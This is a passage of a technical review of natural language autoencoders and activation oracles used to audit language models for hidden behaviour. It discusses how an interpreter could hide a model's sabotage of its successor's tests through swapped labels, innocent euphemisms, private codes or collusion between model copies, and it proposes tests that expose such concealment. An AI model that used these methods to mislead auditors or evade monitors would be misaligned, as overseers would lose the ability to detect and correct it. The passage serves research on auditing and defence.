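The failures don't settle that question either. Agents with an NLA failed in at least 85 percent of their investigations of the Haiku model, and six AuditBench models never described their behaviour correctly. An interpreter concealing something could produce such results, but so could a faint signal, a badly chosen layer, or an agent that overlooks a correct description.

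## Whether reconstructing the activation keeps the interpreter truthful

NLA training penalizes a verbalizer for leaving out the subject's sabotage, because the omission makes the reconstruction worse. It does much less to discourage false descriptions, because they can carry the same information as true ones.

### The training objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the verbalizer $V$ and the reconstructor $R$ together to reduce the average reconstruction error

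$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid \mathbf{h})}\left[\|\mathbf{h} - R(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is an activation from one layer of the subject, scaled to length one, and $z$ is a description that the verbalizer writes for it. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2}$$

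where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstructor scores 1. One that ignores the description and always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

The verbalizer is a full copy of the subject. It is given a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's input vector. The reconstructor keeps only the subject's layers up to the one under study. It processes the verbalizer's description, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its last vector into the predicted activation.

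Both copies first train on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers cut text snippets off at random points and ask Opus which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The prompt tells Opus to focus on what the model must be "thinking about" at that point. Opus sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the activation. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict activations from the summaries. This warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

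Reinforcement learning then replaces the summaries with a reward. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and each one earns more the closer its reconstruction comes to the original:

$$r(\mathbf{h}, z) = -\|\mathbf{h} - R(z)\|_2^2$$

Training makes the better-scoring descriptions more likely. In practice, the researchers take the logarithm of the error. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the new descriptions. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

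Nothing in this reward requires readable text. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while their FVE rose. The researchers therefore also penalize the verbalizer for drifting from its starting point, so that it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(\mathbf{h}, z)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(V(\cdot \mid \mathbf{h})\,\|\,V_0(\cdot \mid \mathbf{h})\big)\right]$$

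Here $V_0$ is the verbalizer after the warm start, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Bazzani and Mossing set $\beta$ to 0.01. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial writing style. It also preserves whatever the verbalizer learned in the warm start, whether true or false.

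### What an omission costs

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the subject's activations contain a state such as an intention to sabotage, which adds a vector of length $a$ in a direction of its own. If the descriptions give no hint of this state, the reconstructor can do no better than add the average amount, $pa$, every time. It is then off by $(1-p)a$ when the state is present and by $pa$ when it is absent, so the average squared error rises by

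$$p(1-p)^2a^2 + (1-p)p^2a^2 = p(1-p)\,a^2$$

This cost is the basis of the argument that NLA training favors honest descriptions.

The average penalty for omitting the state is largest when the state is present half the time. It is close to zero when the state is rare, although the verbalizer still loses reward each time the state occurs. If the state is present in every activation, $p$ is 1 and the penalty is zero, because the reconstructor can learn the constant and add it without the text. An NLA trained on a suspect's activations could therefore fail to report a goal that is always active, as the "leaf" oracle may have done. Such a state can still appear in the text, since the NLA for the Claude Haiku 3.5 model with a hidden motive mentioned reward models even on unrelated prompts. The strength of that state may have varied, or the NLA may have kept mentioning a topic that added little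 to its reward.

Reconstruction also puts little pressure on the interpreter to report a state that accounts for little of the variance. A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.7 leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained. If every description omitted a secret that accounts for 1 percent of the variance, the score would fall by at most 0.01.

### True labels and swapped labels

A misleading description need not increase the reconstruction error. Suppose a subject's activation is a single number, +1 when it is sabotaging a test and −1 when it is running the test properly, with both equally common. The average is 0 and the variance is 1. The verbalizer may write one word, "sabotage" or "testing".

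| Verbalizer writes | Reconstructor expects | Squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true label | The true label | 0 | 1 |
| The opposite label | The opposite label | 0 | 1 |
| "Software" in both cases | Nothing useful | 1 | 0 |
| The opposite label | The true label | 4 | −3 |

The verbalizer in the second row calls every act of sabotage "testing", and the reconstruction is perfect. The same holds for longer texts. If $\pi$ is any one-to-one exchange of descriptions, a verbalizer that writes $\pi(z)$ instead of $z$ loses nothing as long as the reconstructor undoes the exchange:

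$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))\big) = R(z)$$

The last row shows why the starting point matters. If both parts begin with the true labels and only the verbalizer swaps them, it does far worse than before, so the reward favors staying truthful. If both begin with swapped labels, the reward favors keeping them swapped just as strongly. The penalty for drifting strengthens the effect in both cases.

Unrelated models would have to develop such a code during training, while two copies of the subject could share one from the start. Suppose the subject has learned to associate sabotage with the phrase "routine maintenance". Both copies inherit the association, so the verbalizer writes "routine maintenance", the reconstructor recovers the sabotage activation, and the auditor reads something harmless. The verbalizer may just be using the subject's vocabulary. If it chose the phrase to protect the subject,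 this would be collusion, but the reconstruction score would be the same. The reconstructor needs no motive in either case, because its training rewards it for decoding whatever the verbalizer writes.

### Tests for a hidden code

To look for steganography, which is hiding a message in innocent-looking text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the NLAs' descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. A code that depends on particular words or their arrangement should not survive this. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions and compressing the text into two or three sentences each lowered it substantially, but both also remove information, so the loss is not clear evidence of a code.

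*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar result for a publicly released NLA that reads Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another model reworded 60 descriptions without changing their meaning. The median rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1 percent as far as substituting a description of a different activation did, while shuffling the words moved it 15.2 percent as far. The paper suggests that the interpreter and reconstructor may share a convention about word order, but word order also carries meaning in ordinary English. About one rewording in twenty moved the reconstruction more than 25 percent as far, for reasons not visible in the text. The rewording model was also from the Qwen family, so it may share some conventions with the NLA.

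These tests are good evidence against codes in the wording, but they would not detect swapped labels. A reconstructor that has learned to decode "testing" as sabotage would probably decode a paraphrase or a French translation the same way, because both still mean testing.

Replacing the reconstructor is a better test. In the example above, a reconstructor that learned the true labels would give the swapped verbalizer an FVE of −3, revealing the swap. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tried this on small NLAs that described artificial stories and marketplace scenes. The texts came from fill-in-the-blank templates, so the truth of every claim was known. Dingeto changed one claim at a time and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction depended on some false claims.

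Dingeto then used a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions. With it, only 8 to 23 percent of claims in the affected blanks influenced the reconstruction, down from 53 to 89 percent, while true claims kept their influence. The false wording therefore carried information that only the original reconstructor could use. In one case, the false wording filled a blank whose value appeared later in the text than the activation, so the subject had no access to the right answer.

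These codes appeared even though nobody rewarded secrecy and the NLAs started from correct descriptions. Starting from correct descriptions is therefore less protective than the table suggests, at least when the verbalizer has to fill in details it cannot read. The templates may have made codes unusually easy to form, because every description had the same blanks and only a few possible words for each.

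*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* summarizes some evidence from Anurin on full-sized NLAs. Anurin gave one model's reconstructor descriptions from another model's verbalizer. The descriptions remained usable, but the swap lost the equivalent of roughly 20 to 60 percent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Much of the content is evidently in plain language that any reconstructor can use. The loss could come from a private code or from real differences between the two models.

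Editing a description tests the meaning of its words more directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". They changed the description so that it pointed to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two activations to the model's own. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model became much more likely to give the odd number.

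If the labels had been swapped, both experiments would have produced the wrong effect, so the reconstructor seems to use the ordinary meaning of these words. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state influences the model's behavior but doubt that this makes it a belief about rewards, since a representation of the instructions would respond in the same way. The method also covers only the words that someone thinks to edit. An auditor would have no reason to test "routine maintenance", for example, unless they already suspected it was a euphemism.

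### How many claims are true

NLA descriptions often contain claims that the subject's text plainly contradicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims that the Opus 4.6 NLA made about ordinary text and check each one. Roughly 64 percent of claims about themes were right, compared with 28 percent of claims about named people, places or things and 24 percent of claims about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually close to the text's topic. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

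The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout reinforcement learning, while the quality of the writing declined. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a separate reward for accuracy, but the descriptions became vague when they applied this reward throughout training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim in the final description was more likely to be true if it also appeared in earlier descriptions. They therefore look for themes and repeated claims, and give little weight to a single detail. This is sensible for random inventions but helps less with systematic errors, since a verbalizer that consistently calls sabotage "testing" would repeat the error at every token.

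The reconstructor might help separate true claims from false ones. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than removing a false one. Among false claims, removing those related to the text increased the error more, on average, than removing unrelated ones. Both patterns were very noisy, so the researchers consider the reconstructor a weak check on any individual claim.

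Šekrst and Geld take these results as a sign that the reconstructor rewards closeness rather than truth. Naming the wrong king from the right dynasty still moves the reconstruction closer to the original activation. They also point out that if false claims reliably lowered the reward, training should have made them rarer. The test deleted only claims about the text, so it didn't cover claims about what the model was doing, which matter most in an audit.

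Their own example is a description with two parts: a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part alone may be enough to identify the activation. If so, replacing the second part with a false purpose would change the score only to the extent that the new wording happened to shift the reconstruction.

Dingeto found that the reconstruction rarely depends on specific claims. A released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative, and only about 2 percent of the replacements made a noticeable difference. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. The score remained high after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked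 the content words, which suggests that it depends on the general subject of the text.

### Starting an NLA on slogans and falsehoods

If the warm start determines what the verbalizer's words mean, a bad warm start should have lasting effects. Zhang and Turner tested this in 2026 by repeating Anthropic's training recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start.

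In one version, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its descriptions. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, or about 12 percent of the run. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries through metaphors, such as comparing a list of shops to Carthage's merchant networks. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9 percent of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6 percent after 200.

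The reward explains why these slogans disappeared. A sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information about the activation, and it uses up part of a description limited to 150 tokens. A metaphor takes more words than a plain statement of the same fact.

For a third version, Zhang and Turner told Claude to make only false statements related to the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The table compares this NLA with one trained on normal summaries. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the claims in both NLAs' descriptions were plausible, meaning true of the text.

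| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA first trained on false statements ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the normal NLA, though over 99 percent of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning made it slightly more truthful and made the normal NLA considerably less truthful. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* concludes that these results suggest rewarding reconstruction doesn't remove false claims.

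A few true words may have carried most of the information, with the false claims adding little. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when instructed to say nothing true. Another NLA, whose warm start used only the paragraph about those last words, reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may have varied with the text in a way that the reconstructor learned to decode, as in the example with swapped labels. A high FVE is compatible with both explanations, and nobody has distinguished between them.

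The experiment used a small, older model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's recipe. Even the normal NLA was much less accurate than the Opus 4.6 NLA, which got 64 percent of themes and 24 percent of details right. The two studies used different judges and counted claims differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the Opus NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, despite being more accurate, which is another reason not to treat FVE as a measure of truthfulness.

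An NLA that started from a deceptive subject would also differ from one that learned to make every statement false, because its warm start would teach it ordinary summaries of ordinary text and any inherited tendency to mislead would concern only a few states. If the slogan results carry over, reinforcement learning would remove a habit that appears in every description, such as a general assurance that the model is safe. It would put little pressure on the NLA to correct a false account that appears only with the state it misdescribes, because such an account helps the reconstructor identify that state.

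### What a high score certifies

A good reconstruction shows that the description belongs to the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this with an NLA's own reconstructor. For each activation, the paper compared the reconstruction from the correct description with reconstructions from eight descriptions of other activations. The reconstruction from the correct description was closer to the activation in all 320 comparisons.

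The result was very different when only one claim was changed. In one conversation, for example, the description said that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the altered version said copyright. The original came closer to the activation than the altered version only 60.2 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. With just 35 conversations, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 47 to 73 percent, so the reconstructor may have been unable to detect the false claims. The test also treats every original claim as true. Since NLAs often confabulate, some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would make the reconstructor look worse than it is.

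The geometry explains why one false claim matters so little. The reconstruction already misses the true activation by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. For perpendicular movements, the new error $\theta'$ follows from the old error $\theta$ and the movement $\delta$ by

$$\cos\theta' = \cos\theta\,\cos\delta$$

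With $\theta = 22°$ and $\delta = 1.6°$, the error grows by only about 0.06 degrees, which matches the paper's measured average for false claims. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees. The verbalizer can therefore get a higher reward for a false claim in convenient wording than for a true one in less convenient wording.

A description can also be true and score well without being useful. In one experiment by Bazzani and Mossing, a reconstructor that was given the last 12 tokens of the subject's text instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64. An auditor would learn nothing new from a verbalizer that quoted those tokens, because they are already in the transcript. Anthropic's NLAs sometimes quote the text, although their descriptions are too short to reproduce all of it.

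More training doesn't reliably help. Bazzani and Mossing found that every ability they tested improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs got worse at indicating how the subject had silently solved a math problem and when a book excerpt was written. They suggest that details useful to an auditor may contribute little to the reconstruction, so training may replace them with details that contribute more.

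For the model that secretly sabotages its successor's tests, a high FVE would therefore show that the NLA's descriptions distinguish most of its activations. If the sabotage is a large part of some activations and absent from others, the descriptions of the two groups probably differ in some way. Whether they describe it as sabotage depends on what the verbalizer's words meant when reinforcement learning began, which FVE doesn't measure.

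## Training choices and tests that reduce the risk

An NLA's words tend to keep the meanings they had when reinforcement learning began, so its starting weights are very important. An auditor also chooses which model's activations an interpreter learns from and what counts as a correct answer. Tests after training can show whether the interpreter is guessing or leaving something out, but they are much less able to show whether it is hiding something on purpose.

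### Choosing the starting weights

An auditor who suspects a model of sabotaging its successor's tests could initialize an interpreter from that model, a checkpoint from before the suspected training, a related model such as the previous release, or another company's model.

Starting the interpreter as a copy of the suspect model doesn't reduce accuracy, and it gives the interpreter every concept the suspect has. This guards against errors by an interpreter that never learned the relevant concepts, such as ordinary Haiku 3.5, which never learned of the invented Oxford study. It doesn't guard against inherited concealment, and it makes correct answers harder to interpret. Millicent Li and colleagues trained an interpreter on facts about people from made-up countries and had it read the activations of two subject models. Averaged over six attributes, its answers matched those facts 24 percent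 of the time when the subject had also learned them and 27 percent when the subject had never seen them. The interpreter's own knowledge of the facts produced correct answers whether or not the subject knew them.

An interpreter started from an earlier checkpoint of the model doesn't inherit what the model learned later, including any habit of hiding what it learned. This helps only if the problem arose after that checkpoint. If the model picked up an unwanted goal during pretraining, an interpreter started from the checkpoint just before reinforcement learning inherits that goal too. An even earlier checkpoint rules out more possible origins, but leaves the interpreter less well matched to the activations it has to read.

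Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured this loss by applying NLAs trained on four original models to fine-tuned versions, without retraining. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{MSE}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{fine-tuned}}, \mathbf{h}_{\text{original}})}{\sigma^2}$$

Here MSE is the mean squared difference between the two models' activations for the same token, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the original model's activations across neutral prompts. A shift of 1 is about as large as the usual variation in activations between neutral prompts. The table gives results for 20 Taboo versions of each model, on prompts about the game and on neutral prompts.

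| Original model | Median shift, game | Median shift, neutral | Change in FVE, game | Change in FVE, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.09 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | 0.10 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −0.08 |

Light fine-tuning lowered reconstruction scores little or not at all for the Qwen and Gemma NLAs. The Llama NLA's scores fell much more, mainly on prompts about the game, where the secret matters most, but they were still about as high as those for the original Qwen model. The Qwen NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which differed too much from the original model after further pretraining on more than 5.5 trillion tokens. Because a good average on ordinary text can hide a large loss on suspicious prompts, an auditor should check reconstruction on those prompts directly.

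Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start their NLAs for frontier models from a checkpoint taken after supervised fine-tuning or early in reinforcement learning. They report that the NLAs transfer well to other versions of the same model, though they didn't study this carefully. Reusing an NLA also saves the money needed to train a new one for every checkpoint. The reinforcement learning for one Gemma-3-27B NLA took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

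A related model can interpret the subject's activations almost as accurately as a copy can, as Li and colleagues found with the previous Llama release. Using one guards against traits that came only from the subject's own training. But companies often reuse data and methods between releases, so the two models may still share traits.

An independent model offers the most protection against a shared goal but loses the most accuracy. Even with a pretrained projection, the larger Llama in the same experiment described full activations much worse than a copy of the subject did. The projection may also lose the states an auditor cares about. Researchers fit it to ordinary web text, where an intention to sabotage is rare, so mistranslating that state would barely affect the average error. Independence also doesn't remove mistakes that most language models share, such as the false explanation about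 carrying the 1.

A clean earlier checkpoint is therefore the best default starting point for the interpreter when one exists and the later training was light. An interpreter initialized from the suspect model is still useful for generating leads, because an auditor can check what it reports. Its failure to report a problem is poor evidence that the suspect model has none.

### Choosing whose activations to train on

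It is safer to train the interpreter on activations from models that lack the secret, and then apply it to the suspect model. Starting from clean weights is not enough, because every oracle in Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment started from ordinary Qwen, and the one trained on the "leaf" model's activations still learned to omit "leaf".

If the suspect has changed too much for this to work, an auditor could mix its activations with those of an earlier checkpoint. Training doesn't penalize an NLA for omitting a goal that is always active in the suspect. In an equal mixture, the goal would be present in half of the activations, the proportion at which the penalty for omitting it is largest. A mixture might also protect an activation oracle, if its blind spot comes from treating a constant signal as background. No known experiment has tested this.

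Training on many models with planted behaviours teaches an interpreter to report traits that vary between models, and a wider variety of behaviours helps up to a point. Shenoy and colleagues trained introspection adapters for Qwen3-14B on one to seven categories of behaviour. As they added categories, correct reports of new behaviours from the training categories rose from 20.5 to 64.4 percent. On AuditBench, whose models have different kinds of behaviour and resist disclosing them, correct reports rose from 1.9 percent with one category to 10.0 percent with five, then levelled off.

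The mix of training data also affects what an adapter tends to report. For some AuditBench models built on Llama, adding harmless role-play to the data lowered the average rate of correct reports from 40.5 to 25.6 percent. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harmful behaviour. Training mostly on harmful examples could make it report harmful behaviour that is not there, so an auditor also needs to test the adapter on harmless models.

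### Measured outcomes and admitted uncertainty

Many training answers come from another model that saw the subject's prompt. Bauer and colleagues argue that the activations often don't contain enough information to support the answers in the LatentQA dataset, so training on those answers may reward guessing. When they replaced only this dataset in the original training recipe, their oracle gave more specific answers and did better across their tests.

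Training on answers based on measured outcomes also avoids rewarding an interpreter for plausible stories that don't match what the subject model did. For Qwen3-8B, this kind of training more than doubled the share of fully correct statements about the effect of a hint. But it can teach an interpreter to read a cause only if the activations contain information about that cause.

Bazzani and Mossing tested this with multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right answer in 30 examples and a wrong one in the final question. When Qwen3-8B got the final question wrong, a judge used an NLA description to decide whether the square had caused the error. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and giving the NLA more layers didn't help. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that NLAs and other activation tools were no better than the transcript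 alone for predicting which prompt edits would change a model's behavior.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, an interpreter trained on outcomes would learn to predict them from general knowledge of the model, and its answers could become more accurate without describing the activations any better.

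Training an interpreter to admit uncertainty targets confabulation more directly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points, and "I can't tell" earns nothing. An interpreter that is right with probability $p$ gains from answering only if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The interpreter has reason to guess every time unless errors are penalized. With a penalty of 3 points, it should answer only when it is at least 75 percent likely to be right.

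Bazzani and Mossing tried something similar with their NLAs. A judge model compared each description with the subject's text and with four likely continuations, and gave it a score $s$ from 1 to 9. They then added

$$\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

to the reconstruction reward, with $\beta$ chosen so that this term accounted for about half of the variation in reward. When they used it throughout training, the NLA learned to be vague. For an announcement from a Korean language program that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the other wrote "likely university setting". Applying the extra reward only for 50 steps at the end made claims about the text substantially more accurate with little added vagueness, though the NLA became somewhat less sensitive to concepts that the researchers injected.

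The judge ignored claims it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state, so this reward discourages inventing facts such as a university but doesn't discourage describing sabotage as innocent. Rewarding uncertainty could also make concealment easier, because an interpreter that is concealing something could answer that it can't tell.

Dingeto instead proposes training the model under study to make its activations easier to decode, and measures how much this worsens its language modelling. Only a developer can do this, and the audit would then cover the retrained model rather than the original.

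### Withholding and swapping activations

The easiest test to run is to ask the interpreter the same questions without the activations. If accuracy falls, the interpreter was using them; otherwise, they contributed nothing to the score. The test can't reveal omissions, because an interpreter that describes sabotage as "software testing" may give the same bland answer either way.

Another useful test for oracles is to reword the question while keeping the activation fixed. If the answer changes, it depends on more than the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings shifted their scores by as much as 10 percentage points. NLAs avoid this problem because their prompt never changes, so a mention of sabotage in an NLA description can't come from the auditor's question.

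In a swap test, the auditor keeps the question and replaces the activation with one from another text or model. The answer should change to match the new activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a readout that ranks a fixed list of candidate concepts, and checks whether the ranking changes after a swap. Because the list is fixed, a change in phrasing alone doesn't count as a response to the swap.

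Blasi Núñez and colleagues did arithmetic on activations and found that NLA descriptions responded strongly to the vector. For analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". With activations taken at the position of the word itself, descriptions of the result included the expected fourth word ("queen" in this example) 80 to 87 percent of the time and almost never included the subtracted word. The rate was still 77 to 82 percent for analogies in which the added third word alone never led the NLA to the answer. So the descriptions were not just free associations with one of the inputs, although everyday words are much easier to read from activations than a hidden goal.

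Millicent Li and colleagues suggest a test suited to copies, in which an auditor collects prompts that the subject and the interpreter answer differently, then checks whether the subject's activations change the interpreter's answer. This addresses the main weakness of a copy, which is that its own guesses usually agree with the subject's answers.

If a swap makes no difference, the interpreter may be unable to read the state or may be withholding it. The cause can also be the layer the activations come from. Bazzani and Mossing injected 58 known concepts into Qwen3-8B at layer 12, and their standard NLA described these concepts more reliably from activations at layer 12 or 18 than at layer 24, the layer it was trained on.

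### Facts that only one model knows

An auditor can teach the interpreter invented facts that the subject has never seen. If the interpreter then answers questions about those facts more accurately than chance, the information must come from the interpreter, as it did for the people from made-up countries. The auditor could also use real events from after the subject's training cutoff.

The reverse test gives the facts only to the subject. A correct answer is then good evidence that the interpreter read the fact from the activations. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the subject may have learned the fact without representing it at that moment. A linear probe on the same activations can help identify the cause. If the probe recovers the fact and the interpreter doesn't, the interpreter failed to read it. If neither recovers it, the activations may not contain the fact.

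### Planted secrets and several readers

To find blind spots, an auditor can plant a different secret in each of several versions of a model and compare interpreters trained on those versions. If an interpreter does worse than the others only on the secret from its own training, it has a blind spot. If every fine-tuned interpreter does worse than one trained on the original model, the fine-tuning has damaged the general ability to read activations. The Taboo oracles showed both problems.

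Planted secrets also help auditors choose which layer to take activations from. Torrielli and colleagues found that the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was right 6 percent of the time with activations from halfway through the model and 41 percent of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through. An auditor who tried only the middle could have concluded that the oracle had a blind spot when the problem was the choice of layer.

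The test also needs examples with no secret, because otherwise an interpreter that always reports one would score well. When Bazzani and Mossing used NLA descriptions to detect invented records, about 1 percent of descriptions from honest transcripts triggered a false alarm. The introspection adapter also raised false alarms, producing claims of sandbagging from models that didn't sandbag.

### Looking inside the interpreter

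A probe inside the interpreter can show whether information was missing or was left out of the answer. If the probe finds "leaf" but the interpreter answers something else, the information reached the interpreter but didn't make it into the answer. If the probe finds nothing, the problem is more likely to be in the activation or in how it was read.

An auditor should apply the probe to the interpreter's vectors before the interpreter starts writing, and should test the probe on subjects that contributed nothing to its training. Bersia and Gaintseva's probe met neither condition. They also removed part of the interpreter's training in the middle layers. Such a removal gives better evidence if it doesn't also help interpreters without the blind spot.

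Another comparison is with a probe on the subject's own activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a system by Chalnev, similar to an NLA, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better. An interpreter may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor whose trigger other methods can detect but the model can't state.

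All these probes require the auditor to know what to look for. An auditor with a list of possible secrets can more simply have the oracle score each one. Scoring this way, Torrielli and colleagues' oracles found the secret word in about a quarter of the cases where none of twenty free answers had named it. Neither method shows why the word was missing from the answer.

### Editing a description

NLAs allow a test of whether words in a description mean what they appear to mean. The auditor changes the description $z$ to an edited version $z'$, reconstructs an activation from each, and adds the difference to the subject's own activation:

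$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z), \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If the words have their ordinary meaning and the subject uses the state they describe, the subject's behavior should change to match the edit.

In the couplet about a rabbit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description of the activation at the line break. They altered only that activation. At strengths of 0.5 and above, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit failed about half the time, and some endings were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

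The rhyme is weak evidence of a plan, because adding "mouse" to the description may have just made the word more likely. The reward experiment avoids this problem because the edited descriptions didn't mention the numbers that Opus then gave. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the token that closed the reward formula in the system prompt, and averaged the resulting vectors. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions. The edits raised the rate of odd numbers, which the user had asked for, more than a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

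However, this was a single prompt, and the original behavior was fragile. Small changes to the reward formula altered how often Opus chose even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

An edit can fail even when the description is correct, because the edit was made at the wrong layer. Replacing the whole activation at the line break with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. An effect in the opposite direction would be more worrying than no effect, since it could mean that the NLA had swapped the labels.

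In the sabotage case, an auditor could change "routine maintenance" to "sabotage" in the description. If the original phrase is accurate, the edit should make sabotage more likely. If the phrase is a private label for sabotage, the edit might have no effect or even make sabotage less likely. An AI agent could try such edits on every recurring phrase, which would help when the auditor doesn't know which words to suspect. Editing can't reveal a state that the description never mentions.

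### Checking against other evidence

Some of the best support for an NLA description comes from records the NLA had no access to. Early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, NLA descriptions from well before the reply suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected, and later found, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The verbalizer could have made up the Russian user, but a made-up detail would be unlikely to lead researchers to a real fault in the data.

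Other interpretability methods can also check a description. In one test, researchers rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which trace how internal features affect an output, also showed an early representation of a number ending in 91. The graphs support this account of the calculation, but not necessarily the references to deception in the description of the reported answer.

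### The value of a second interpreter

An auditor could have two interpreters read the same activations and investigate whenever either reports a problem. If each misses a fraction $q$ of the cases and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, both miss with probability

$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

Suppose two interpreters each miss 30 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, they miss the same case 9 percent of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, that rises to $0.09 + 0.8 \times 0.21 = 0.258$, or about 26 percent. The second interpreter then adds little, because it misses 86 percent of what the first misses.

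Adding a weaker interpreter whose errors are independent can catch more cases than adding another good copy. If a copy misses 30 percent of cases and an unrelated interpreter misses 60 percent, with independent errors, both miss only $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$, or 18 percent. This pair misses fewer cases than the two copies as long as the correlation between the unrelated interpreter's errors and the copy's is below about 0.35.

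No known study has measured this correlation for interpreters. An auditor could estimate it with planted secrets, but the estimate might not apply to concealment. Two copies could make unrelated mistakes about "moon" and "leaf" and still both hide sabotage because they share a goal. Their agreement that a model is safe would then be weak evidence, but any disagreement would still be worth investigating.

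### Choices and tests compared

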